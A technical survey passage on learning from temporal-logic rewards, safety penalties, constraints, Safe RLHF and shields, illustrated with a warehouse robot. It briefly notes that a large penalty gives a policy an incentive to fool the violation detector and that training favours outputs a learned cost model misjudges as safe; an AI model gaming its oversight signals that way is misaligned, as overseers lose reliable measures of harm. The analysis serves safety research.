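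An auditor can check a finished machine without trusting the language model that wrote it. The robot's machine has two states in which a run can continue and four possible labels, so there are eight cases to inspect. Checking them proves that every label leads to exactly one next state, that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that no reward follows a violation. The auditor can only estimate whether the machine matches the request, and that estimate depends on the language model. If the model left out the people zone and wrote a machine for "eventually delivered" alone, every transition would still be well defined and every reward 0 or 1.

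## What can be proved about learning from temporal-logic rewards

An auditor can inspect every transition of a reward machine, but what happens in the warehouse depends on the policy that training produces. Designers would like to rely on a theorem: every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a translation from formulas to rewards optimality preserving if

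$$\Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\text{reward}) \subseteq \Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\varphi)$$

where each Π is a set of optimal policies. The translation may use the states, the actions, the labels and the formula, but not the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. The inclusion has to hold whatever those probabilities turn out to be.

For runs of a fixed length H, a temporal-logic formula can be translated into a reward of 1 given only at the end of a satisfying run. The expected return is then γ^H times the probability of satisfying the formula. Since γ^H is the same for every policy, ranking policies by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by that probability.

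### Why discounting breaks the theorem

The robot's reward machine gives its reward on delivery, and the reward is discounted, so a late delivery is worth less. Suppose a third route along the edge of the people zone takes 20 steps, but the robot slips into the zone in 10% of runs. The expected return of this route is 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74, while the 60-step detour, which always satisfies the formula, has a return of 0.55. The optimal policy for this reward therefore enters the zone in one run out of ten.

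A discount factor above 0.9974 would make the detour the better choice. If the detour took 600 steps, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9998. Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of machine and discount factor works for every set of transition probabilities, even for the simple formula "eventually reach the goal". In their counterexample, the agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves on to the goal with probability q at each step. The proof has three steps:

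1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. Only action 1 reaches the goal, so the reward must give it a higher return, by some margin.
2. Lower p slightly and raise q slightly above 0. The discounted return depends almost entirely on the early steps, where hardly anything has changed, so action 1 still has the higher return.
3. Action 2 now reaches the goal with probability 1, since the agent leaves the waiting room sooner or later. Action 1 reaches it only with probability p.

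With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival, p = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the return is 0.98 for action 1 and 0.01 for action 2, although action 2 is more likely to satisfy the formula. The proof does not rely on the machine having finite memory, so it covers every bounded, discounted reward that depends on the history of the run. A similar argument works for safety formulas.

If the discounted reward gets this example right because nobody wants to wait 10,000 steps for a parcel, then "eventually" was the wrong word, and the designers should have written a deadline into the formula.

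### Average reward

Another solution is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Take a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step in Delivered and 0 in Working and Violated, and that moves from Delivered to Violated if the robot enters the zone later. A run that satisfies the robot's formula eventually stays in Delivered forever, so its long-run average is 1, while every other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. Alur and colleagues prove the same for all safety and reachability formulas.

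Average reward fails for formulas about repetition, such as "always eventually at the charging dock". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains why with a comparison of two policies, adapted here to the dock. The first policy visits the dock every ten steps. The second is at the dock at every step in half of its runs and never gets there in the other half. With a reward of 1 per visit, the first averages 0.1 and the second 0.5, but the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. Alur and colleagues proved that every finite reward machine that reads only labels also ranks policies wrongly for this formula in some environment. In 2021 they left open whether a machine built for a particular environment's states and actions could succeed.

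### The construction of Hahn and colleagues

Hahn and colleagues solve the repetition problem by changing the environment as well as the reward. Their method covers all ω-regular objectives. This class strictly generalises LTL (*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, 2025).

The method first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, which marks some of its transitions as accepting. An endless run satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton is limit-deterministic, meaning that in the part containing the accepting transitions, each label leads to at most one next state. Before the automaton enters that part, the agent may have to guess what the rest of the run will look like, which it does through an extra action. Earlier work used deterministic Rabin automata, which can have several alternative acceptance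 conditions, and rewarded one of them. Hahn and colleagues give an example on a four-cell grid where rewarding any single condition fails to produce the right policy, because chance decides which condition the agent can meet.

The program then joins the automaton to the environment and adds a final state, the sink. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the sink. A run that would take infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. The learner also doesn't have to work out where in the environment a run can keep accepting forever. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) points out that this makes the method easy to combine with ordinary learning algorithms.

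The sink can also reward runs that violate the formula. After a delivery, every further step outside the people zone is an accepting transition for the robot. If it takes five of them and then rolls into the zone, it has violated the formula, but with ζ = 0.99 it had a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, of reaching the sink first. In general, if a(π) is the probability that policy π satisfies the formula in the joined environment and f(π) is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its permanent pattern, then

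$$a(\pi) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{sink}) \;\le\; a(\pi) + (1-\zeta)\, f(\pi)$$

Let Δ be the difference in a(π) between the best policies and the next best, counting only deterministic policies on the joined states, and let f_max be the largest f(π). The policy most likely to reach the sink is optimal for the formula if (1 − ζ) f_max < Δ. For example, if f_max = 50 and Δ = 0.01, ζ must be above 0.9998. A suitable ζ always exists, but f_max and Δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues stress that the learner therefore cannot calculate ζ, and in practice people set it to a high default.

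A designer who accepts a small loss doesn't need to know Δ, because the inequality also shows that the chosen policy loses at most (1 − ζ) f_max in satisfaction probability. If every possible transition has probability at least p_min and the joined environment has n states, then f_max is at most n/p_minⁿ. For n = 10 and p_min = 0.1, this worst-case limit is 10¹¹. Guaranteeing a small loss from this limit requires 1 − ζ to be well below 10⁻¹¹, which makes the sink almost unreachable in training.

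If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy that always reaches the sink also always satisfies the formula. Even then, a low ζ can mislead a learning program. In one test by Hahn and colleagues, the agent chose between two paths. One had many accepting transitions but ended badly, and the other had none but ended well. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, the bad path would reach the sink with probability 0.999999. At low ζ, Q-learning rated both paths equally good after 20,000 training runs. It chose the right one reliably only when ζ was high enough. With suitable settings, the method found the correct satisfaction probability in all 21 test environments, which had at most 122 states. A model checker that had the full transition probabilities confirmed the results.

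*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses a related construction with two discount factors instead of a sink. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and discounts later rewards by β, while other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. The return lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches the satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1, provided (1 − γ)/(1 − β) goes to 0.

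With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the policy that visits the dock every ten steps gets a return of about 0.92 and the one that fails in half its runs gets 0.5, so the ranking is now correct. If the reliable policy visits the dock only every 1,000 steps, its return falls to about 0.10 and the ranking is wrong again, so the right parameter depends on the environment here too.

### Near-optimal policies

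Training rarely ends with an exactly optimal policy, so designers also want any policy that is nearly optimal for the reward to be nearly optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for any loss in satisfaction probability that designers will tolerate, every policy whose return is close enough to optimal stays within that loss. The translation may modify the environment, as the sink does, provided that each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the real one. They prove that no robust translation exists from safety or reachability formulas to discounted rewards.

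The reason is that a tiny change in the environment can change which policy is most likely to satisfy a formula. Suppose the robot parks beside the people zone on a level floor and never moves. It satisfies "always outside the zone" with probability 1. If the floor slopes slightly and the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the zone at each step, it will eventually enter, so the probability of satisfying the formula drops to 0. Suppose the only alternative is a gamble that almost always ends in the zone but has a small chance of keeping the robot outside forever. The gamble is far worse than parking if the floor is level, but better if it slopes.

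The slope affects a discounted return much less. With a penalty of 1 for entering the zone and γ = 0.99, it lowers the parked robot's return only from 0 to −0.0001. A policy that maximizes a discounted reward on the slope is therefore nearly optimal for that reward on the level floor. If the translation were robust, the policy would also be nearly optimal for the formula on the level floor. The gamble is not, so the translation is not robust.

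The theorem doesn't contradict the results with ζ or γ close to 1, because those parameters depend on the transition probabilities. It concerns a single translation that can't depend on those probabilities.

### How many samples are enough

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds how long the robot has to train. It gives a number of samples N after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the best one. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for the class of safety formulas. Average reward can encode every safety formula exactly, so it has no general PAC guarantee either.

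Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finite-horizon. The robot's formula is not finite-horizon, so it cannot be learned with that guarantee.

They explain the negative result with two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In environment A, action 1 leads to the goal h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise, either action leaves the agent in g. In environment B, the two actions swap roles. The formula is "eventually h", which an agent that knows its environment can satisfy with probability 1 by repeating the right action.

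Until the agent sees a transition out of g, the environments look identical. The probability of seeing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p equal to one in a million and 10,000 samples, this is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the agent has to guess, so in at least one of the environments its chance of learning a good policy is at most about 50.5%. Mixing the actions doesn't help, because the satisfaction probabilities of any policy in A and B add up to 1. To be right with 90% confidence, the agent needs at least ln(0.2)/ln(1 − p) samples:

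| Probability p | Chance that 10,000 samples reveal the environment, at most | Samples needed for 90% confidence, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 161 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 16,094 |
| 0.000001 | 1% | 1.6 million |
| 0.000000001 | 0.001% | 1.6 billion |

No fixed N is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all formulas without a finite horizon by relabelling the states of similar environments. In their experiments on such examples, several published algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

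A deadline removes the problem because it makes rare transitions unimportant. If the agent has to reach h within 60 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.00006, so picking the wrong action lowers the probability of success by at most that much. For the robot, "deliver within 60 steps and stay outside the zone during those steps" has a PAC guarantee. However, this formula permits the robot to enter the zone on step 61, so the designers need a horizon that covers its whole period of operation. Longer horizons generally need more data.

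Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities also restores a guarantee. In the two-environment example, if the agent knows that p is at least 0.001, about 1,610 samples are enough for 90% confidence. A designer can read such a bound from a simulator's code. On a real warehouse floor, the bound is a guess, because a wheel may slip in a way nobody has seen yet. Alur and colleagues also cite a PAC algorithm that needs to know only which transitions are possible. In the example, the agent can identify the right action from that information without any samples.

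Discounted versions of LTL instead change the objective. In geometric LTL, a 2017 proposal that Yang and colleagues discuss, every temporal operator has a random time limit. If the limit has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, it averages 100 steps. The robot parked on the slope then satisfies "always outside the zone" with a probability of about 0.9999, close to the probability of 1 on the level floor. But a robot that deliberately drives into the zone after 1,000 steps also satisfies the formula with a probability of about 0.99996. Yang and colleagues left open whether objectives like geometric LTL are learnable with a PAC guarantee. They conjectured that the objectives used by methods like the sink construction are learnable if ζ stays fixed, but the guarantee would then cover only the modified objective.

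Some algorithms have a weaker guarantee. They return a policy and the smallest error bound that can be proved for it, but that bound can be 1, which rules out nothing.

### Differentiable simulation

Recent work mostly tries to speed up learning, since rewards from automata are sparse. Bozkurt and colleagues use simulators that can calculate how a small change in an action affects later states. An ordinary label switches abruptly between true and false, so the learner can't use it to calculate how such a change affects the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues replace the label with a probability, the sigmoid of the margin by which the state meets the condition. The automaton is then in each of its states with some probability, and the reward changes smoothly with the robot's actions.

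They state a limit on how far the smooth return can differ from the original one, but the limit is too low. Their proof uses the probability that the soft labels misread all propositions at once, although misreading one can be enough to make the returns differ. For example, the robot might stand still forever, with a margin of 5 from both the zone and a delivery. With its automaton, β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the original return is 0 and the stated limit is less than 0.005. But at every step, the soft label for "delivered" shifts about 0.7% of the probability in Working to Delivered, so the smooth return is about 0.5.

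The experiments are more encouraging. On a simulated cart with a pole, algorithms that used the smooth reward's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't use these gradients, learned nothing useful in 100 million steps in any of its five runs, and PPO failed in one run. The gradient-based algorithms also did better on three simulated walking robots. When Bozkurt and colleagues gave the same algorithms the original, abrupt rewards, performance dropped sharply, so the smoothing probably explains most of the gain. However, they use returns as a proxy for satisfaction probabilities, which smooth returns can overstate.

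### Reachability-based value functions

Sharpless, So and colleagues, in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, define the value of a state as the highest robustness that any sequence of actions can achieve from there, rather than as a sum of rewards. Computing one value for reaching the shelf and another for avoiding the zone, then taking the smaller, does not always give the right answer. If boxes block the detour, the robot can reach the shelf by crossing the zone, and it can avoid the zone by standing still. Both values are positive, so the smaller one is too, even though no plan reaches the shelf while avoiding the zone.

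Their theorems provide a correct decomposition. For the robot, they first compute, for each state, how safely it can stay outside the zone forever. The task then becomes a single problem of staying outside the zone until the robot reaches the shelf in a state from which it can continue to stay outside. With several goals, the method repeats this for every subset of the remaining goals, so N goals need 2^N − 1 values, or 1,023 for ten. For goals the robot must revisit forever, they prove that a new update rule converges to the correct value as the discount factor goes to 1.

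The proofs assume a deterministic system, so they don't cover wheels that slip at random. They also apply to exact values, which the learning algorithm approximates with neural networks. Sharpless and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods in simulation, and they tested the approach on real drones and a four-legged robot. Those results are evidence of how well the algorithm performs, but they don't prove that the trained networks satisfy the formula.

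### Automatic refinement of specifications

A formula can be correct but give too little guidance for learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for the parts of a task on which the learned policy succeeds too rarely. It then tries four repairs in turn: narrowing the target or safe region, adding a waypoint, narrowing the region where the next part starts, and adding an alternative path. In a nine-room example, an intermediate target region contains a trap that the agent cannot escape, and AutoSpec excludes the trap from that region.

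Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. A policy that satisfies the refined formula in 95% of runs therefore satisfies the original in at least 95%. The proof does not show that refinement preserves optimality, meaning that the best policy for the refined formula is also the best for the original. The guarantee also holds trivially for a refined formula that no run can satisfy. To guard against useless refinements, the program trains a policy on each candidate formula and keeps the candidate only if the measured success rate exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, existing algorithms learned tasks from the refined formulas that they had failed to learn from the originals.

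## Combining a reward with penalties, constraints and priorities

A temporal-logic formula can replace a learned reward or decide when the robot receives it. Designers can also keep the learned reward as it is and add a separate safety requirement to the training objective. Write J(π) for the expected return and C(π) for the expected cost. If a run costs 1 when the robot enters the people zone and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the probability of a violation. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare three ways of combining the two:

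- **Penalty:** maximise J(π) − P · C(π) for a fixed number P.
- **Constraint:** maximise J(π) among the policies with C(π) ≤ d. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
- **Lexicographic order:** find the policies with the lowest possible C(π), and among those maximise J(π). Reward matters only between equally safe policies, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters agree.

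Suppose the reward is 1 on delivery, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The robot can again take either the 20-step edge route, which leads into the zone in 10% of runs, or the safe 60-step detour.

| Objective | Best policy | Violation probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Edge route | 10% | 0.82 |
| Penalty, P = 2 | Edge route | 10% | 0.82 |
| Penalty, P = 5 | Detour | 0% | 0.55 |
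| Constraint, d = 5% | Each route in half of the runs | 5% | 0.68 |
| Lexicographic | Detour | 0% | 0.55 |

If boxes block the detour, the objectives differ more. With P = 5, the robot takes the edge route because 0.82 − 0.5 is better than the 0 it gets for standing still. With the constraint, it takes the edge route in half of the runs, and with the lexicographic order, it never moves.

An optimal policy under the constraint meets the limit if any policy can. An optimal policy under the lexicographic order has the lowest violation probability that the environment allows. Under the penalty, the guarantee for an optimal policy depends on the size of P.

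### How large the penalty must be

A global bound lets designers calculate a sufficient penalty without knowing anything else about the reward network. The robot's return lies between 0 and 100, so no change of policy can gain more than 100. The penalty therefore favours the safer policy π over π′, whatever the network's weights are, if

$$P \cdot \left(C(\pi') - C(\pi)\right) > 100$$

A difference of 1 percentage point in violation probability requires a penalty above 10,000, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points requires one above 100,000. The optimal policy's violation probability is therefore at most 100/P above the lowest achievable one. With P = 10,000, that is 1 percentage point, or up to ten extra entries a day in a warehouse with 1,000 daily runs. These figures are for the worst case, and in the example with two routes, any penalty above 2.7 is enough.

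The calculation assumes a violation reduces the return by the full P no matter when it happens. If the training program discounts the penalty like any other reward, a violation at step 500 reduces the return by only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ · P, or about 66 for P = 10,000.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied when a finite penalty prevents all avoidable failures. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as any other policy that does so. They prove that some finite penalty produces a safe value function, and that every larger penalty does too. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that there is an upper limit on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure itself.

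In a deterministic system, a deterministic policy violates the requirement either always or never, so the penalty does not have to be large enough to make small differences in probability matter. Suppose the robot's run ends when it enters the zone, at most ten steps after entry has become unavoidable. The formula of Massiani and colleagues then gives a sufficient penalty of about 12.7. If the robot can keep collecting reward inside the zone, the same argument gives about 112.

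The required penalty grows exponentially with T, because a later penalty is discounted more. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. Discounting divides the value of a reward by e for each unit of delay. The penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and 295 if it takes five. They therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest sign of failure, which here is crossing the edge.

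A poorly chosen reward also raises the required penalty. For a simulated satellite, a reward given only at the target orbit needed at most a very small penalty. A reward for being near the right altitude at any speed needed a penalty of 111 times the reward, because the satellite also received it on paths where a crash was already unavoidable. Learned rewards probably resemble the second kind more often, since few labellers can tell from a short clip whether a crash is still avoidable.

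These results don't cover wheels that slip at random. *The Oversight Game* (2025) allows randomness but assumes that every unsafe policy has a violation probability of at least η. A sufficient penalty is then the largest reward difference per step divided by (1 − γ)η. For the robot with η = 1%, this is 1/(0.01 × 0.01), or 10,000 again.

No such η exists if policies can randomise freely, because a policy can then take the unsafe route with arbitrarily small probability. But with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single reward, so η only needs to hold for deterministic policies. Designers still can't calculate that η without the transition probabilities.

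Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems in practice, although in theory no penalty is too large. They also leave open whether their theorem holds for policies and value functions that neural networks only approximate.

### How the bound and the penalty interfere

With a penalty of 10,000, the total for a run lies between −10,000 and 100 instead of between 0 and 100. The upper limit is still 100, so no rare exploit can produce an enormous total. Any proof that relied on the lower limit of 0 must be redone.

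Designers who need a score between 0 and 1 may therefore force the total into that range, but this can remove the penalty. Suppose the robot takes the short route and enters the zone at step 8, where the learned reward is 0. With the penalty, the run's return is about −9,227. If the training program clips each step's total to between 0 and 1, the total for step 8 becomes 0, as it would be without the penalty. The short route is again worth 0.82 and the detour 0.55, so the robot drives through the zone.

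A sigmoid does little better, since the penalty can lower the score for the step of entry by at most 0.73. Any method that forces each step's total into the range from 0 to 1 limits the penalty to 1, whatever P the designers chose. Raising the probability of a violation by one percentage point then lowers the expected total by at most 0.01, while the task can add up to 100.

Rescaling each run's total avoids this problem. Adding 10,000 and dividing by 10,100 puts every total between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Runs without a violation then score between 0.990 and 1. In general, if a difference of η in violation probability must always outweigh task performance, the task reward can use only about the top fraction η of the range. The penalty can therefore fit within the bound, but the learner has to learn which deliveries are good from differences in the third or fourth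 decimal place.

The penalty also weakens the limit that Pinsker's inequality places on over-optimization, because that limit is proportional to M, the width of the error's range. Without the penalty, M was 200. If the detector that triggers the penalty can be wrong, the error can be as large as 10,100 in either direction, and M grows to 20,200. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the gap between proxy and intended return could then change by as much as 2,020 instead of 20. The penalty also creates a strong incentive to fool the detector. If π0 enters the zone in 10% of runs, hiding those entries raises the average total by 1,000, which is ten times the maximum return from the task itself.

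Correct proofs of the reward's range and the penalty's size don't establish how the two compare in the final training signal, because the code may clip, scale or squash them. An auditor has to find the range of that signal and check that the penalty for a violation still outweighs the task reward after every such step.

### Limits on expected cost

A constraint keeps reward and cost apart, so each can have its own bound. To find a policy that meets the constraint, most programs nevertheless add the two together with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

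$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)\right]$$

The program alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. It raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it, though never below 0, when the cost is below d. Designers choose an acceptable cost, d, instead of guessing a penalty.

The right multiplier alone does not guarantee that a policy meets the limit. In the two-route example with a 5% limit, the right λ is about 2.7. At that value, the edge route, the detour and every mixture of them are equally good. That includes always taking the edge route, which violates the requirement in 10% of runs. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions, where only one penalty makes the best permitted policy optimal, and it makes every other policy optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone don't suit tasks with a nonzero allowed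 risk.

A limit on the average also permits rare severe violations. Suppose the cost is the number of steps spent in the people zone and the limit is an average of 1 per run. The robot may spend one step there in every run, or 100 steps in one run out of a hundred, although the second case is far more dangerous for a person in the zone. Discounting loosens the limit further. If each entry costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the discounted cost must stay below 0.01, the robot may enter the zone at step 500 of every run, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007.

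### Limits on probability and on every run

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of the average cost. With a limit of 1%, the robot must stay out of the zone in at least 99% of runs, no matter how late in a run an entry would occur. The constraint does not limit what happens in the remaining 1%. To limit severity, designers can instead constrain the average cost over the worst 1% of runs, called the conditional value at risk. In the example above, this average is 1 for the robot that spends one step in the zone in every run and 100 for the one that concentrates its violations.

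An almost-sure constraint requires the limit to hold with probability 1. Massiani and colleagues show that if the limit is zero, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process without the actions that make failure unavoidable, so an optimal policy doesn't need to randomise. (Shields remove such actions while the robot runs.) But if the wheels can slip into the zone from every path to the shelf, the robot can satisfy the constraint only by never delivering.

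Most of these guarantees describe the policy at the end of training. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) enforces a chance constraint in every training run, including the first. The agent must satisfy a temporal-logic formula with at least a required probability. The formula has a deadline, such as completing a delivery within a given time, and the agent collects reward from a second task in the time left over. The agent's state includes its position, the remaining time and the state of the automaton that tracks the formula. Before each action, the program calculates the worst-case probability of still satisfying the formula afterwards. If that probability is below the required level, the program chooses an action that leads towards satisfaction.

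For example, suppose the robot is five moves from the shelf, each move succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and a failed move sets it back by at most one. With five steps left, it arrives in time with probability at least 0.9⁵, or 59%. With seven steps left, it can fail once and still arrive in time, so the probability is at least 85%. If the required level is 80%, the robot has to set off for the shelf with at least seven steps left. The method doesn't need exact transition probabilities, but the designers must know which transitions are possible and which of them are likely enough. If they overestimate how reliably the wheels grip, the guarantee no longer holds.

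### Safety ranked above reward

No finite penalty P reproduces a lexicographic order in every environment, because some environments have differences in violation probability smaller than 100/P. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe result. The axiom contradicts continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that let a single utility number represent preferences. They prove that preferences satisfying Safety First need two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the reward.

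If future values are discounted, a lexicographic objective has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where runs start. A lexicographic objective also keeps the two scores separate, so the learned reward keeps its global bound.

The disadvantage is that no amount of reward can compensate for any risk. The robot would accept a detour of 10,000 steps to reduce a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the zone. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that designers can't trade off at all may be uncommon in practice.

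Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for lexicographic objectives. Estimated values are almost never exactly equal, so the algorithms treat actions as equally safe if their values differ by less than a tolerance τ. For small problems with bounded rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that learning converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than every difference between the true values of two actions, but nobody knows those differences in advance. They also prove that, for any τ, the loss in the safety score is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the limit. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.1.

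Their experiments tested the strict order in simulation. In a grid world where 10% of moves went in a random direction, one of their algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as the competing methods and earned more. In a traffic intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random, though it still increased its reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. But avoiding crashes was supposed to come before everything else, so the result shows that a trained policy can be far from the optimum that the theorem describes.

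### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained training to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was more harmful, and to label each response safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model fits the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and an extra term pushes the cost above 0 for unsafe responses and below 0 for safe ones.

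"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" starts from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most 0. This was considered too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost instead and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0. Counting negative costs as 0 would prevent this offsetting.

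Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, calculated from pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and by 238 for harmlessness.

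Human labels make this stronger evidence than a fall in the learned cost, which *BeaverTails* (2023) used to assess an earlier run. However, the improvement over Alpaca-7B reflects three rounds of new data as well as the constraint.

Dai and colleagues also compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the responses, and by its ratings none of the fixed weights did as well. This is somewhat surprising in theory, because training also includes a KL penalty with weight β, which makes the best policy for a given λ unique: the exponential reweighting of π0 described earlier, applied to the reward minus λ times the cost. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should therefore lead to the same policy. The adjusted multiplier probably did better because of the way λ changes during training, or because a good fixed weight lay between the tested ones.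 Massiani and colleagues, by contrast, cite a benchmark of control tasks in which simple penalties did better than specialised constrained algorithms.

The exponential reweighting also means that no finite λ can enforce the original requirement on every response. If a harmful and a harmless response have the same reward and their costs differ by 1, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.1 the ratio of the harmful response's probability to the harmless one's is about 22,000 times smaller than under π0, but the harmful response's probability never reaches zero.

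### Constraints on a learned cost

The cost model is a learned proxy. In the three rounds, it correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses as safe or unsafe, so in the last round it misjudged about one in seven. A proof that the average cost is below the limit would apply only to this model's output. Training also favours responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, since they can earn reward without raising the measured cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if and only if its learned cost is at most 0, so under this definition the cost model cannot be wrong.

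Later work has mostly changed the form of the constraint or the way training enforces it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. If the reward and cost are both bounded, the combined signal, apart from the KL terms, stays bounded however large λ becomes. At λ = 99, the reward gets 1% of the weight, the same share that the task had after rescaling the penalised return. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

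*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, requires the constraint to hold with high confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple test of this kind. If costs lie between −1 and 1, an average of −0.08 over 1,000 fresh responses is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true average is below 0. Such a test needs a global bound on the cost, because without one a response too rare to appear in the sample could change the true average by any amount. The conclusion applies only to the learned cost and to prompts like those in the test.

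Among other successors, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. None of these methods establishes that a low learned cost means little harm.

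Constraints for robots can also be learned. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a signal temporal logic formula with missing numbers, such as "always stay at least x metres away from people". A person labels runs as safe or unsafe, one program estimates x from the labels, and another uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy under that constraint. In their simulations, these policies did nearly as well as policies trained with the true constraint. But if the estimate is 0.8 metres and people need 1 metre, a robot that always keeps 0.9 metres away satisfies the learned constraint in every run while being too close to people.

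## Shields and other filters on actions

Penalties and constraints work through training, so how well the robot obeys them depends on the trained policy. A filter on actions instead checks each action while the robot runs, before the motors carry it out, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Its safety guarantee does not depend on the reward. If a badly trained reward model gave 1 for every step inside the people zone and 0 elsewhere, the policy would try to enter on every run, and a correct filter would stop it every time.

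Someone auditing the filter can therefore ignore the reward network. But unlike a reward, the filter needs a model of what the robot's actions do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute such a filter in advance from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. They call it a shield.

### Computing a shield for a robot that has to brake

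Suppose the robot drives straight towards the people zone, which is d cells away, at a speed v between 0 and 3. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes v by at most 1, and then moves v cells. It is in the zone once d is 0 or less. At d = 3 and v = 3, the robot is still outside the zone but can no longer avoid entering it, because even full braking moves it 2 cells and then 1. At d = 4 and the same speed, it can stop just in time.

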